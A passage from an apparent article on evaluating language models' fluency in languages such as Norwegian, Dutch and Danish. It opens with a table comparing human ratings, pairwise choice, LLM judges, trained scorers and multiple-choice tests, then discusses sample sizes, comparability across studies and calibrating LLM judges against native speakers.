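| Five-point ratings | paid reading time for every new model | depends on rubric and training of raters | any with enough raters; 47 varieties in MENLO | rubric may reward polish; good models bunch at the top |
| Choosing between two texts | as above, and rises fast with more models | 83% agreement with the consensus in Norwegian | any with enough raters | hides whether both texts are poor |
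| Error annotation | highest, needs trained annotators | depends on how strict each annotator is | any with trained annotators | very short texts collect few marks |
| Overlap with a reference | almost nothing once references exist | same score every time | any with references | favours the reference's wording, even if it sounds translated |
| LLM judge | small fee per text | changes with the prompt and with model updates | nearly all, but less reliable in small ones | favours long answers, its own output and content over language |
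| Trained scorer | one-off training, then very cheap | same score for the same text | checked against native speakers' fluency ratings in Norwegian | misses errors absent from its training pairs |
| Multiple choice | almost nothing | high if the test setup is identical | many, through translation | ignores writing |

Defenders of multiple choice can point out from this table that direct measures cost more and give noisier results. With 100 prompts, the win rate between two equally fluent models has a standard error of about 5 points. A result of 60% is therefore barely distinguishable from a draw, and showing that a model wins 55% of the time takes about 400 prompts. A multiple-choice test with 2,000 questions has a standard error of about 1 point.

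Scores are also harder to compare between studies. A win rate depends on the opponent, as in the Norwegian writing tasks, where every score is relative to Llama 3.1 8B. Dutch and Danish raters apply different standards when they give a fluency score of 4. A multiple-choice test, by contrast, has the same answer key for everyone, and a developer can rerun it years later.

These are good reasons to keep using multiple choice for knowledge and comprehension, but weaker reasons to use it for fluency. Small sampling error doesn't help when a test measures something other than fluency. The Norwegian comprehension test would have ranked Qwen first in fluency however many questions it had. Multiple-choice scores aren't fully comparable either, as Mistral's widely differing results on translated ARC showed.

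Human evaluation also takes less time if people only check the software. Chung and Freienthal suggest having native speakers rate about 100 texts in the target language, testing whether an LLM judge ranks the models in the same order, and calibrating the judge if it doesn't. At the Norwegian pace of three to four minutes per pair, three Dutch speakers could each compare 100 pairs in a combined 15 to 20 hours.
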